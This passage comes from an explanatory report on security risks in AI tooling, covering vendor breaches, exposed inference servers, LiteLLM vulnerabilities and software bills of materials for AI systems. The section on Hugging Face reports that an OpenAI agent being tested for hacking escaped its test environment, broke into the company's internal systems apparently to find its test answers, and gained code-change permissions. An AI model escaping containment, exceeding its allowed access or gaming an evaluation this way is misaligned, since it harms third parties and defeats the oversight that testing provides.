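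The attackers exported names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) states that the attackers got no chats, API requests, passwords or keys. The exported information could still help someone write a convincing phishing email to people who are likely to hold OpenAI keys. Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, more than two weeks after detecting the intrusion, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. OpenAI first described those affected as API users, then added in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users, whom it had already notified. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

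The breaches at Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, exposed more sensitive data. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026 and found that a criminal group had taken billing information and secrets. The second began on 23 October, when attackers breached a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. They used that company to reach Fireworks the next day and got datasets and other customer data.

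Notion, a workspace app, was one of the affected customers. It used Fireworks to run open models and to classify how its own customers used AI. Fireworks told Notion about the incident on 2 November, and four days later warned that the attackers might have accessed customer data. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. It is unclear which breach exposed the transcripts, but if it was the second, Notion's users had their data exposed through a breach at a company two steps further down the chain.

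### Retention, deletion and closure

Some providers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store a prompt after answering it. The security company Dragos tested such promises with canary tokens, which are unique web links and fake credentials. Its researchers put each token in a prompt sent to only one provider, so anyone who later used the token must have got it from that prompt. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting tokens in about two million prompts.

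The test ran from July to November 2026 and uncovered break-ins at three inference providers. None of the three had noticed, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, the attacker copied every request that the researchers sent during a few short periods in late October. These included some that the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the stolen requests had asked for zero retention, but deleting a prompt after answering it doesn't help if an intruder has already copied it.

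Other providers appear to have ignored the setting. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Someone posted one link in a Chinese workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it, which means a copy of the prompt had survived. A link opened immediately would show only that a machine had read the prompt. Sending prompts to American resellers of the lab's models did not help, because the same system opened those links too.

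OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many inference providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing 125 endpoints from its zero-retention option, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Most customers can't run a test of this size, but they can plant a few canary tokens in their own prompts and traces.

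Deletion is just as hard to check. Notion deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks once it learned of the breach, but this could not remove the copies the attackers already had. The safest way to limit retention is to send less data. Miggo Security advises companies to remove sensitive data before it reaches a monitoring service. The support assistant could replace customers' names and account numbers with placeholders before exporting a trace.

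A provider can also change its terms. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that if consumers allowed it to train on their chats, it would keep those chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change did not cover commercial customers, but a contract that fixes the retention period still protects a company better than a settings page does.

A provider can also close. OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, a hosted experiment tracker, and Neptune shut down its service to outside customers about three months later. Customers had to export their records before then or lose the history of how they trained their models. A team can prepare by regularly exporting its records in a format that another tool can read.

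### Three flaws in LangSmith

In June 2025 the security company Noma disclosed a flaw in the public library where LangSmith's users share prompts and agents. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could publish an agent set to route all its traffic through the attacker's server. A user who tried the agent would have revealed their prompts, any uploaded files and possibly their OpenAI key. Noma had reported the problem on 29 October 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix eight days later. LangChain stressed, in a statement quoted by BeyondMachines, that the flaw affected only people who chose to use a malicious public prompt. Malicious packages also affect only people who choose to use them, yet thousands of people install them.

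Miggo Security reported a second flaw in LangSmith on 1 December 2025, which could let an attacker take over a logged-in user's account if the user visited a malicious website. Every LangSmith customer was vulnerable at the same time, but LangChain could protect all its cloud customers with one change, which it made by 20 December. Customers who ran LangSmith on their own servers had to install a patch themselves, which came out on 20 December. LangChain found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

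Customers who use the cloud version of LangSmith still have to patch its client library, which they install on their own servers. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-59152* describes a flaw in versions of that library before 0.8.18. An outsider could make a customer's server upload one of its private files to LangSmith, where anyone with permission to view the traces could read it, including a contractor who was supposed to see only traces.

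### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers to its test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its published packages and container images were clean.

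Hugging Face's later investigation found that the only customer content the agent had accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to the test. The agent had also read operational records about dataset searches, according to the company's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, the agent also gained permission to change some of the company's source code.

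The danger for users was that an intruder with such access might have replaced a model that thousands of companies download. Hugging Face found no sign of this, and an operator who had recorded the hashes of its approved models before July could check independently that those files had not changed.

While investigating, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with hosted commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

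### Frameworks that nobody manages

Self-run tools often enter a company without anyone deciding to adopt them. For example, a developer installs Ollama, a free program for running open models, as an experiment. It works, so the developer changes a setting to let colleagues connect from other machines. If the server is in the cloud and its firewall is loose, strangers can connect too. The developer later moves to another project, and colleagues keep using the tool. Because nobody bought it, it appears in no purchasing record or inventory, and nobody is responsible for updating it.

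Many AI tools are especially dangerous in this position because their makers designed them for trusted networks. Ray is designed to accept programs over the network and run them on many machines, but by default it did not verify who sent them. Researchers registered this flaw as CVE-2023-48022, using the standard numbering for publicly known vulnerabilities. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed the entry because its documentation told users to keep Ray inside a controlled network.

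In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters for at least seven months, stealing credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. In November 2025 it reported a second campaign, in which compromised clusters attacked other clusters automatically. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, but nobody has established how many of them the attackers entered. Ray has since added an access token, but operators have to turn it on.

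The dispute made the problem harder to notice. A typical scanner compares the version of each installed package with a list of vulnerable versions and recommends the first fixed one. Anyscale did not accept that any version was faulty, so there was no fixed version to recommend, and some scanners leave out disputed entries. The risk also depended on the network, since the same version of Ray could be safe behind a firewall and open to anyone without one. A scanner that reads only version numbers can't detect this difference, so a team has to scan its own addresses from outside to find an exposed server.

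Nobody disputed the flaws in two other popular tools. MLflow had one (CVE-2023-1177) that let outsiders read files on servers running versions before 2.2.1. Langflow, a visual tool for building AI agents, had one (CVE-2025-3248) in versions before 1.3.0 that let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, CISA added the Langflow flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. Upgrading fixed both flaws, but servers that their owners have forgotten remain vulnerable.

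Estimates of the number of exposed Ollama servers vary widely. Cisco found about 1,100 in 2025, while the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000, in 130 countries, in January 2026. Much of the gap probably comes from different methods rather than a few months of growth. Cisco ran a quick search, whereas the larger study collected scans over most of a year and counted every address that appeared at any time. Because home connections change addresses, the larger study may have counted some machines more than once. Even so, the true number is probably far above 1,100.

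Attackers search for these servers systematically. In January 2026 the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 sessions in which outsiders probed systems running language models, according to FIR Risk's *INTEL-3* (2026). Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counted nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on decoys that imitated real AI deployments. Both figures measure attempts, not successful break-ins, but with this much probing an exposed server is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

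### LiteLLM's vulnerabilities in 2026

A team that does manage its tools still has to keep up with newly discovered flaws. Apart from the malicious releases of March and October, LiteLLM disclosed a series of mistakes in its own gateway during 2026, including these:

| Flaw | What it allowed | Condition | First stable version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | Getting past the login | The operator had turned on an optional login method | 1.83.0 |
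| CVE-2026-42208 | Interfering with the database through the check on API keys | Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-30623 | Running commands through the settings for agent tools | The attacker had a valid LiteLLM key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | Opening management pages without logging in | Three specific conditions, including a gateway the attacker could reach | 1.84.0 |

Pinning a version can block security fixes as well as malware. An operator who pinned version 1.82.6 to avoid the malicious March releases was using a version with the database flaw, and the pin would have blocked the fix.

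A flaw that looks minor because it can be exploited only under certain conditions may still be dangerous when attackers combine it with another. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes how attackers could combine CVE-2026-42271, another flaw in LiteLLM, with CVE-2026-48710 to run code on the gateway without logging in. Researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that used the two together.

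LiteLLM updated its own cloud service before it published CVE-2026-48710. Most teams running the gateway themselves learned about it from the announcement, at the same time as the attackers. Those teams may have only days to act. A flaw in LiteLLM's custom guardrails became public on 10 April, and Zenity's decoys recorded the first attempts to exploit it within days. A team that waits a week before installing new releases would get such a fix too late.

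Trail of Bits has finished reviewing LiteLLM's code, and LiteLLM plans to release the resulting patches over three to four weeks. Patches for the most severe flaws will go first to its private registry.

Even patching quickly can't protect a team from flaws that nobody has reported. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped its test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a server that fetches packages for other machines. Willison (2026) identifies the proxy as JFrog's Artifactory, which many companies run themselves.

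### Which should a team choose?

| | Hosted service | Self-run tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | The provider, some of its suppliers, and anyone who breaks into either | The team, and anyone who breaks into its server |
| Who patches | The provider, for all customers at once; customers still update the client library | The team, usually after the flaw is public |
| Who notices an intrusion | The provider, if it is watching; customers wait to hear | The team, if someone is watching |
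| Who can leave | The customer, if it can export its records; the provider can also close or change its terms | The team can keep the version it has, but may get no more fixes if the project ends |

Hosted services have the clearest advantage in patching, but their record at noticing intrusions is mixed. An engineer at Northflank reviewed the first alert within a minute, and the company made its first network change 18 minutes later. Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the break-in there. But Braintrust learned of its breach from an outside report, and the three inference providers in the Dragos study missed theirs for up to four months. Customers can't assume a specialist company will spot an attacker sooner than they would, so they should watch the usage and billing of every key they hand over.

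A hosted service is the better choice for a small team with nobody to install urgent fixes, especially if the team can avoid sending sensitive details, for example by logging only settings and test scores to an experiment tracker. Self-hosting is better for a team whose data is too sensitive to share, provided it already maintains production servers, makes a named person responsible for updates, and blocks access to the tool from the public internet. Self-hosting without these safeguards is usually the worst option, because nobody does the maintenance that a provider would have done.

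The support assistant's gateway already runs on the company's machines and holds its most valuable keys, so the company has to be able to patch it within a day or two, whatever it decides about the other components. If it can do that, it can probably also run the tracing tool and keep customers' complaints on its own machines. If it can't, it would be safer using a hosted gateway and hosted tracing, with a capped key for each model provider and no customer names in the traces.

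## What does an SBOM contain, and what can it tell you?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of software components. To patch a flaw in its gateway, a company first has to find every machine that runs the affected version, and an SBOM shortens that search. It helps less when the list is incomplete, as it often is for Python software, which makes up much of a typical AI stack.

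### From parts lists to minimum elements

Manufacturers keep a bill of materials for each product so that they know every part in it. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on software bills of materials (SBOMs), said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that SBOMs borrowed this idea. In May 2021 a presidential order called for SBOMs in federal software purchases. Two months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the minimum that each SBOM should contain. Friedman had pressed for a defined minimum so that suppliers would know what to provide and toolmakers would have a common target.

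The 2021 minimum had seven fields: the component's supplier, its name, its version, another identifier, its relationship to other components, the author of the SBOM, and a timestamp. Few SBOMs met even this standard. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 SBOMs that GitHub had generated for popular projects. None complied, because GitHub never filled in the supplier.

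The work later moved to the cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA's *2025 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2025), a draft revision, proposed four new fields. The final version, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), came out on 29 July 2026 and added ten. CISA wrote it with 17 partner agencies, including those of Germany, Japan and India. It replaces the 2021 document but creates no new legal requirement.

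| New fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| Component hash value, component hash algorithm | A fingerprint of the component's file, and the method that produced it |
| Component license | The terms on which others may use the component |
| SBOM generation context | Whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build |
| SBOM tool name, SBOM tool version | The program that generated the list |
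| SBOM version | Whether this is the first edition of the list or a correction |
| SBOM data format name, SBOM data format version | The format that a program needs to understand to read the list |
| SBOM author signature | Evidence of who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since |

The hash matters because one version number can cover several files. A Python package with compiled code usually has a separate wheel for each operating system and processor type, and the hash identifies which one the company used. CISA tells SBOM authors to mark the hash as unknown if they don't have the file, which will often be the case when a tool reads only a project's source code. A tool that scans a finished container may have the same problem, because pip has already unpacked the wheel. The hash is easiest to record during the build, when pip downloads the file.

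The generation context records whether an SBOM was made before, during or after the build, which explains why two SBOMs for the same software can differ even when both were made in good faith. Before the build, a tool can list what the developers asked for, such as numpy in any version. During the build, it can record which version pip chose. Afterwards, it can also list the operating-system packages in the container, but only those it recognises. A company that receives an SBOM without this field can't tell at which stage it was made.

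In the new version, CISA also asks for every component, including transitive dependencies. The 2021 minimum required only top-level dependencies, so an SBOM for vLLM could have listed only its 69 direct ones. SBOM authors who leave something out should also indicate whether they don't know it or are withholding it.

The revision covers AI systems and hosted software but adds no fields for either. For AI, it mentions the information developers publish in descriptions of models and datasets, and leaves the details to separate guidance from the G7 countries. Hosted software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the provider and the customer, so CISA suggests that providers could offer snapshots through an automated interface.

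Nobody has settled which components count as part of a hosted product, either. Friedman recalled a government customer that wanted an inventory reaching down to the load balancer, the equipment that spreads requests across servers. The application's owner probably didn't know which load balancer that was. Similarly, the company's SBOM for the support assistant can list the client library that sends traces to the tracing service, but not the software that receives them.

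### What one entry looks like

The two dominant SBOM formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), maintained by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, maintained by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. Both can express the minimum elements, and CISA tells organisations to accept either. CISA dropped a third format, SWID tags, because few tools produce them.

In CycloneDX, an entry for the support assistant's gateway could look like this:

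```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "BerriAI" },
  "name": "litellm",
  "version": "1.82.6",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 characters)" }],
  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "MIT" } }]
}
```

BerriAI is the company that makes LiteLLM. The "purl" line is a package URL, a standard identifier that combines the registry, name and version, which distinguishes this package from one of the same name on npm. Other parts of the file record which components depend on LiteLLM, and when and with which tool the author made the list.

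### Matching components to published vulnerabilities

Most organisations that use SBOMs want to find known flaws. For the support assistant, the check would work like this:

1. The build pipeline generates an SBOM for the gateway's container and stores it.
2. A scanner reads the package URL of each component.
3. It looks up each one in a vulnerability database such as OSV, which lists the versions that each flaw affects.
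4. It compares the versions. LiteLLM 1.82.6 falls between 1.81.16 and 1.83.6, so the scanner reports CVE-2026-42208, the flaw in the check on API keys.
5. An engineer decides whether the flaw matters here and upgrades to a fixed version.

The company can repeat steps 2 to 4 every day without touching the gateway, because the database changes even when the software doesn't.

The fourth step needs an exact version. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python build tool, and OSV returned two vulnerabilities. When they left out the version, it returned six, with no indication of which ones applied.

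Even when an SBOM lists exact versions, scanners raise many false alarms, because a program may contain a vulnerable package without ever running the faulty part. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, built accurate SBOMs and checked a set of scanner alerts by hand. They judged 92 percent of the alerts to be false, mostly because the program could not reach the vulnerable code. Analyzing which functions the program calls removed 61.9 percent of the false alarms. Out of 100 alerts, that would still leave about 35 false ones and 8 real ones.

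### What VEX adds

Suppliers can reduce this work by publishing a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, in which they mark a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for each listed vulnerability. For example, CVE-2026-35030 lets outsiders get past LiteLLM's login only if the operator has turned on an optional login method. A vendor whose product includes LiteLLM with that method turned off could mark the product "not affected" and give the reason. Its customers' scanners could then hide the alert.

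Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only moves the work of assessing flaws from the customer to the supplier and does nothing to verify the supplier's answer. The objection is fair, though one supplier can do the analysis once for thousands of customers. It is stronger for open-source packages, whose volunteer maintainers may not have time to assess every flaw in every dependency. A "not affected" statement can also stop being true, as in the LiteLLM example when a customer turns on the optional login.

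### Finding a release that turns out to be malicious

An SBOM is more useful when a release is malicious than when it has a vulnerability, because the company doesn't have to work out whether its program reaches the vulnerable code. Any machine that installed the malicious release may have run the malware. The company searches its stored SBOMs for the release's exact package URL. Each match identifies a container image, and the company's deployment records show where that image ran and which keys it could read. The company then isolates those machines and replaces the keys.

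This works only if the company has kept its old SBOMs. A malicious release often stays on PyPI for an hour or two, and the next automatic build may replace it with a clean one. An SBOM made the following day would then list only the clean version, even though the malicious one had already stolen the keys. GitHub can't generate an SBOM for an earlier state of a repository, as Bhuiyan and colleagues point out, so a team that relies on GitHub for its SBOMs has to save a copy with each release.

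The search also misses machines that nobody inventories, such as the engineer's computer on which FutureSearch found the March LiteLLM malware. Companies rarely produce SBOMs for laptops or for the temporary machines that build their software. An SBOM of the finished product might not list a malicious package that ran only during the build. The company also needs installation logs for these machines.

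### How accurate are the generators?

Studies of Python projects do not support CISA's optimism about SBOM tools. In its revision, CISA dropped its advice that recipients tolerate mistakes, on the ground that they can now expect accurate data.

In an early comparison, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran four SBOM generators on 7,876 projects in nine languages and found that the generators often listed different packages for the same project. Yu and colleagues also showed how someone could write a dependency file so that a generator misses a package that the installer still installs.

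Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, tested how such errors affect security checks. They ran five generators on 1,000 PyPI packages and checked the resulting SBOMs with the same scanner. On average, pip would not have installed 75 percent of the dependencies listed in the SBOMs. With cdxgen, the best of the five, an average of 17 percent of the reported vulnerabilities were correct, and the scanner found 21 percent of the real ones. Both figures rose to about 80 percent with the researchers' own generator, which uses pip's method of choosing packages. The test favoured their tool somewhat, because they had also used pip to establish the right answers. But most developers install with pip, so it makes sense for a generator to imitate it.

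Bhuiyan and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2026. They installed the dependencies of 200 Python projects in fresh environments, recorded what pip had installed, and compared this with the output of four generators:

| Generator | Installed components missing from the SBOM | Listed components that pip had not installed | Correct versions among the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 33.6% | 55.6% | 69.8% |
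| GitHub | 42.7% | 66.3% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 65.9% | 86.8% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 67.7% | 79.7% | 27.4% |

The middle column may make the tools look worse than they are. A project can have separate dependency lists for testing or documentation. A generator that includes them is listing real dependencies, even if an ordinary installation leaves them out. The missing components are harder to excuse. The best tool omitted a third of what pip installed, and two of the four omitted about two thirds.

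Different SBOM generators also make different mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 projects in Python, Java and C or C++. On average, the tools agreed on only 8 to 13 percent of packages, depending on the language. The problems remained when the researchers repeated the test a year later, and new versions of a tool often produced different output from earlier versions.

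Many package versions are missing from SBOMs because the projects themselves don't specify them. GitHub's SBOMs contained 9,575 Python entries without a version, and in 62 percent of these cases the project's requirements file named the package but no version. A generator that reads only this file can't report the version, because pip hasn't chosen one yet. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found that some tools leave such packages out and others fill in a guessed version.

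Lockfiles reduce this uncertainty, but a team still has to check what its generator leaves out. Zhou and colleagues tested 2,414 projects in four languages and concluded that generators produce accurate and consistent SBOMs from lockfiles. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) are less confident in *Mind the Gap*, which covers JavaScript and Rust, where lockfiles are standard. Given a lockfile, cdxgen listed nearly all the packages in both languages, but Syft listed only 44 percent of the JavaScript packages and Trivy 33 percent. *Mind the Gap* attributes most of the differences to deliberate choices, such as whether to include packages that only developers need.

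When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. A scanner that receives an empty SBOM reports no vulnerabilities, which an engineer could take to mean that the software has none. The company that runs the support assistant can catch such failures by generating the SBOM inside the build, after pip has finished, and comparing the number of Python entries with the number of packages pip installed.

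### Why AI packages are especially hard to list

Many AI packages contain other people's compiled code. The image library Pillow, one of vLLM's dependencies, ships with several libraries written in C, including libwebp, which reads WebP images. When researchers disclosed a serious flaw in libwebp in September 2023, Pillow's makers had to release a new version with a replacement copy. A company with an SBOM that listed only Pillow could have searched it for libwebp and found nothing. The numpy package also includes a compiled mathematics library. Because pip doesn't install these libraries as separate packages, they don't appear in its records, and even the studies above would not have counted them as missing.

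PEP 770, which Python's maintainers accepted in 2025, addresses this gap by reserving a folder for SBOM files inside each installed package. Whoever builds the Pillow wheel knows which libraries went into it and can list them there. A generator can then copy the list into the SBOM for the whole system. This is more reliable than trying to recognise compiled code afterwards. But PEP 770 does not require anyone to supply a list, so an empty folder does not mean a package contains no other libraries.

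Optional extras cause a different error. A developer who installs `litellm[proxy]` gets the gateway's additional dependencies, while plain `litellm` installs only the library. A generator that reads LiteLLM's metadata without knowing which command the developer used may list too many or too few dependencies. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* traces some of these mistakes to the lack of a single standard way to declare extras.

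AI software also fetches files after installation. vLLM can download a model when it starts, and the model's repository may include Python code. An SBOM generated when the company built the container would list neither. Malware can exploit the same gap. The malicious mistralai release downloaded a program that even a complete list of installed packages would have omitted. The company can close part of this gap by including the model in the container build and blocking later downloads.

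### What an SBOM can't show

Advocates of SBOMs often cite Log4j, a Java logging library with a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. Many companies spent weeks finding out which of their products contained the library. One advocate told Cybersecurity Magazine that an SBOM would not have prevented the flaw, but that organisations with a clear view of their supply chains quickly worked out what they needed to worry about. Finding affected products quickly is the strongest case for SBOMs, and it applies equally to a malicious release once someone has identified it.

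An SBOM gives no warning of a malicious package until the malware is publicly recorded. On the evening of the agent-framework attack, an accurate SBOM would have listed version 1.26.1 with its correct name and hash, and a scanner would have reported no problem with it. The delay can be much longer. For postmark-mcp, the public malware record took nine days to appear. An SBOM also doesn't show what a package sends over the network, so it can't replace a traffic test.

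An SBOM also can't prove that it is complete. The new author signature identifies who issued the list but doesn't show that everything was included. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability doesn't affect a product if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. Yet it treats checks of accuracy and completeness as outside the document's scope, and suggests that recipients use other tools to look for unlisted components. Given the error rates that researchers have measured for Python, an operator can use a match to decide where to look first, but can't conclude that a machine is unaffected just because nothing matches.

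### How advocates reply

Friedman accepts most of these limits. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), he called SBOMs part of basic hygiene and joked that they don't do everything. He argues that a supplier that can't say what is in its software shouldn't be selling it to governments or hospitals. Friedman has a commercial interest in the subject because he advises Spice Labs (which sponsored that conversation), Anchore (which makes Syft) and NetRise, according to SecurityWeek's *SBOM Pioneer Allan Friedman Joins NetRise to Advance Supply Chain Visibility*. But his argument doesn't depend on any of their products.

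Some companies worry that an SBOM would help attackers find weaknesses in their software. Friedman told Tech Transforms, another podcast, that skilled attackers can already take software apart and that automated attacks don't use SBOMs. Suppliers can also share SBOMs privately. His reply is convincing for open-source packages, whose dependencies anyone can read on PyPI, but weaker for a company's private systems, where an SBOM could save an intruder some work.

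Naming components is a harder problem to solve. The vulnerability expert Art Manion told CyberScoop, in *The slow rise of SBOMs meets the rapid advance of AI*, that progress is still blocked because people use different names for the same software. Friedman replied that tools could match similar names instead of requiring identical ones. Package URLs largely solve the naming problem for packages from PyPI, but not for a C library that someone has copied into a wheel. Approximate matching would find more of these copied libraries but would also raise more false alarms.

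Others expect AI to make SBOMs unnecessary. Sounil Yu of the security company Knostic told CyberScoop that he had instructed a coding assistant to write software with no dependencies, which would leave nothing to list. Friedman doubts that this will become normal, and said in June 2026 that coding agents clearly still bring in outside packages. If an agent instead reproduces part of an existing library, it may also reproduce a flaw from that library under a different name, and a scanner that matches names will miss it. CISA suggests that SBOM authors record copied code as if it were a separate component, but they can do this only if they know where the code came from.

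Friedman himself complained that organisations produce SBOMs and then don't use them. He knew of only one asset-management tool (software that tracks a company's machines and programs) that could read them, and blamed security vendors for not adding the feature sooner. His interviewer, Josh Bressers of Anchore, said that more vendors were now adding it and that more customers were writing SBOMs into their contracts. The company behind the support assistant can use SBOMs without waiting for these changes, by storing one with each container image, recording where the image runs, and having a free scanner such as Grype check them all every night.

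## What must be added to an SBOM to describe an AI system?

An ordinary SBOM of the support assistant lists LiteLLM, vLLM, PyTorch and the other packages in its containers, but little of what determines the assistant's answers. It usually omits the fine-tuned model, the base model it was made from and the conversations the outside developer used for fine-tuning. If the developer had published an adapter instead of a whole model, the SBOM would probably omit that too. It also omits the company's prompts, because they aren't packages, and the commercial model, which the company uses over the internet and never installs.

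A company can search its stored SBOMs for a malicious package in minutes. But if researchers discover that someone planted harmful examples in a public dataset, those SBOMs won't show whether the company's model was trained on it. An AI SBOM also lists models, datasets and other AI components, so the company can look these up too.

### The G7's seven clusters

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of 50 minimum elements for an AI SBOM, grouped into seven clusters. The examples below assume that the outside developer started from Qwen-7B, an open language model from Alibaba Cloud.

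| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AI SBOM itself | Generation context: after build |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole system and the data moving through it | Data flow: customer's question → LiteLLM → vLLM or the commercial provider |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits | Description: fine-tuned from Qwen-7B for support conversations |
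| Datasets | 10 | The data behind the models | Sensitivity: includes customers' personal data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system needs to run | Software: the graphics card's firmware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and known vulnerabilities | Controls: a filter that removes account numbers from prompts |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measurements of security and reliability | Operational performance: 99.9 percent uptime |

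All ten metadata elements repeat CISA's general SBOM fields. Outside services belong in the system cluster, because its data flow element includes the external interfaces that a system uses. The model cluster's producer element can name several companies, so it can list both Alibaba Cloud and the developer who fine-tuned the model. The model cluster also includes a hash of the weights.

The dataset elements cover where the data used to train and test models came from, how its creators collected and labelled it, and whether it contains personal or copyrighted material. The company's manuals, which the assistant looks up while it runs, fit better in the system cluster, which can include databases. The infrastructure cluster can link to a separate hardware inventory. The security cluster can link to a list of the model's known vulnerabilities, and the performance cluster can hold test results,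 such as how well the model resists manipulation. No element is specifically for prompts, but the company could list them as system components.

The elements are voluntary. They supplement the general SBOM fields, so the company still has to list its packages.

The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system makes decisions on its own. It recognised that this could help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, particularly an AI agent, but left it out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. Without this element, the model entries for an assistant that can only write replies and one that can issue refunds may be identical. A company can partly make up for this by listing the assistant's permissions among the security controls.

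### One model in two formats

CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5, and Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7. SPDX added support for AI in version 3.0 through two sets of fields, called profiles, one for models and one for datasets.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, shows how to record Qwen-7B. SPDX has fields for much of the same information:

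| Information | CycloneDX 1.7 entry for Qwen-7B | SPDX 3.0 field |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of component | `type`: machine-learning-model | `AIPackage`, a type of software package |
| Exact version | `version`: the commit identifier on Hugging Face | `packageVersion` |
| Maker | `manufacturer`: Alibaba Cloud | `originatedBy` |
| Architecture | `modelArchitecture`: QWenLMHeadModel | `typeOfModel` |
| Training method | `approach`: one of five fixed values | `informationAboutTraining`: free text |
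| Training data | `datasets`: described in place or as separate components | A separate dataset package, linked by `trainedOn` |
| Weaknesses | `technicalLimitations` | `limitation`, `knownBias` |

Models rarely have package-style version numbers, so the guide uses the commit identifier instead. The company should also pin this identifier when it downloads a model. If a repository offers several shrunken copies of a model, each file gets its own identifier to distinguish copies that share the original's name. An entry for a fine-tuned model can list the base model as an ancestor, so a reader can look up the base model's own AI SBOM, if it has one.

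Fixed values make entries easier to search but don't prevent mistakes. The guide's example lists Qwen-7B's training method as "supervised", which the guide defines as training on labelled examples. Developers normally pretrain such a model to predict the next piece of text, which is self-supervised training by the guide's definitions. A format checker would accept either value.

A file can also be valid and contain nothing about AI, because SPDX makes only its core profile mandatory.

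The two formats differ more on newer components. CycloneDX can list outside services and has standard names for tuning methods, including adapters. The guide also covers prompt templates. The SPDX developers left prompts, agents and fine-tuned variants to version 3.1. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for that version on 26 January and warned that features could still change. According to Bennet (2026) in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, the new version includes a profile for services. For the support assistant, which depends on prompts and a hosted model, CycloneDX 1.7 is the easier choice unless a customer asks for SPDX.

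### How the SPDX fields came about

Rajbahadur and colleagues describe how an open working group designed the SPDX fields. The group formed in 2021 and met online every week. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, 20 of them in more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields, drawing partly on existing ways of documenting models and datasets. It kept about three dozen, 11 of which are compulsory for anyone who uses the profiles.

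Early drafts asked for much more, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records, so the group put adoption ahead of completeness. For example, it created one field for biases the developer already knows about instead of trying to list every type of bias. After a question at a conference in Vancouver, the group also replaced free text with structured values for energy use and performance measures, so that programs could search them. SPDX 3.0 came out on 16 April 2024, after about a year of public consultation.

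To test the fields, the researchers extracted 46 requirements from eight studies and found a place in SPDX for every one. At a multinational software company, a separate team found that the fields covered everything in the internal ethics and legal checklists. But when that team tried to document other companies' models automatically, it could fill only 40 percent of the fields. The company behind the support assistant would experience something closer to this last result, because SPDX can have a field for information that nobody has written down.

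### What 97,940 Hugging Face models disclose

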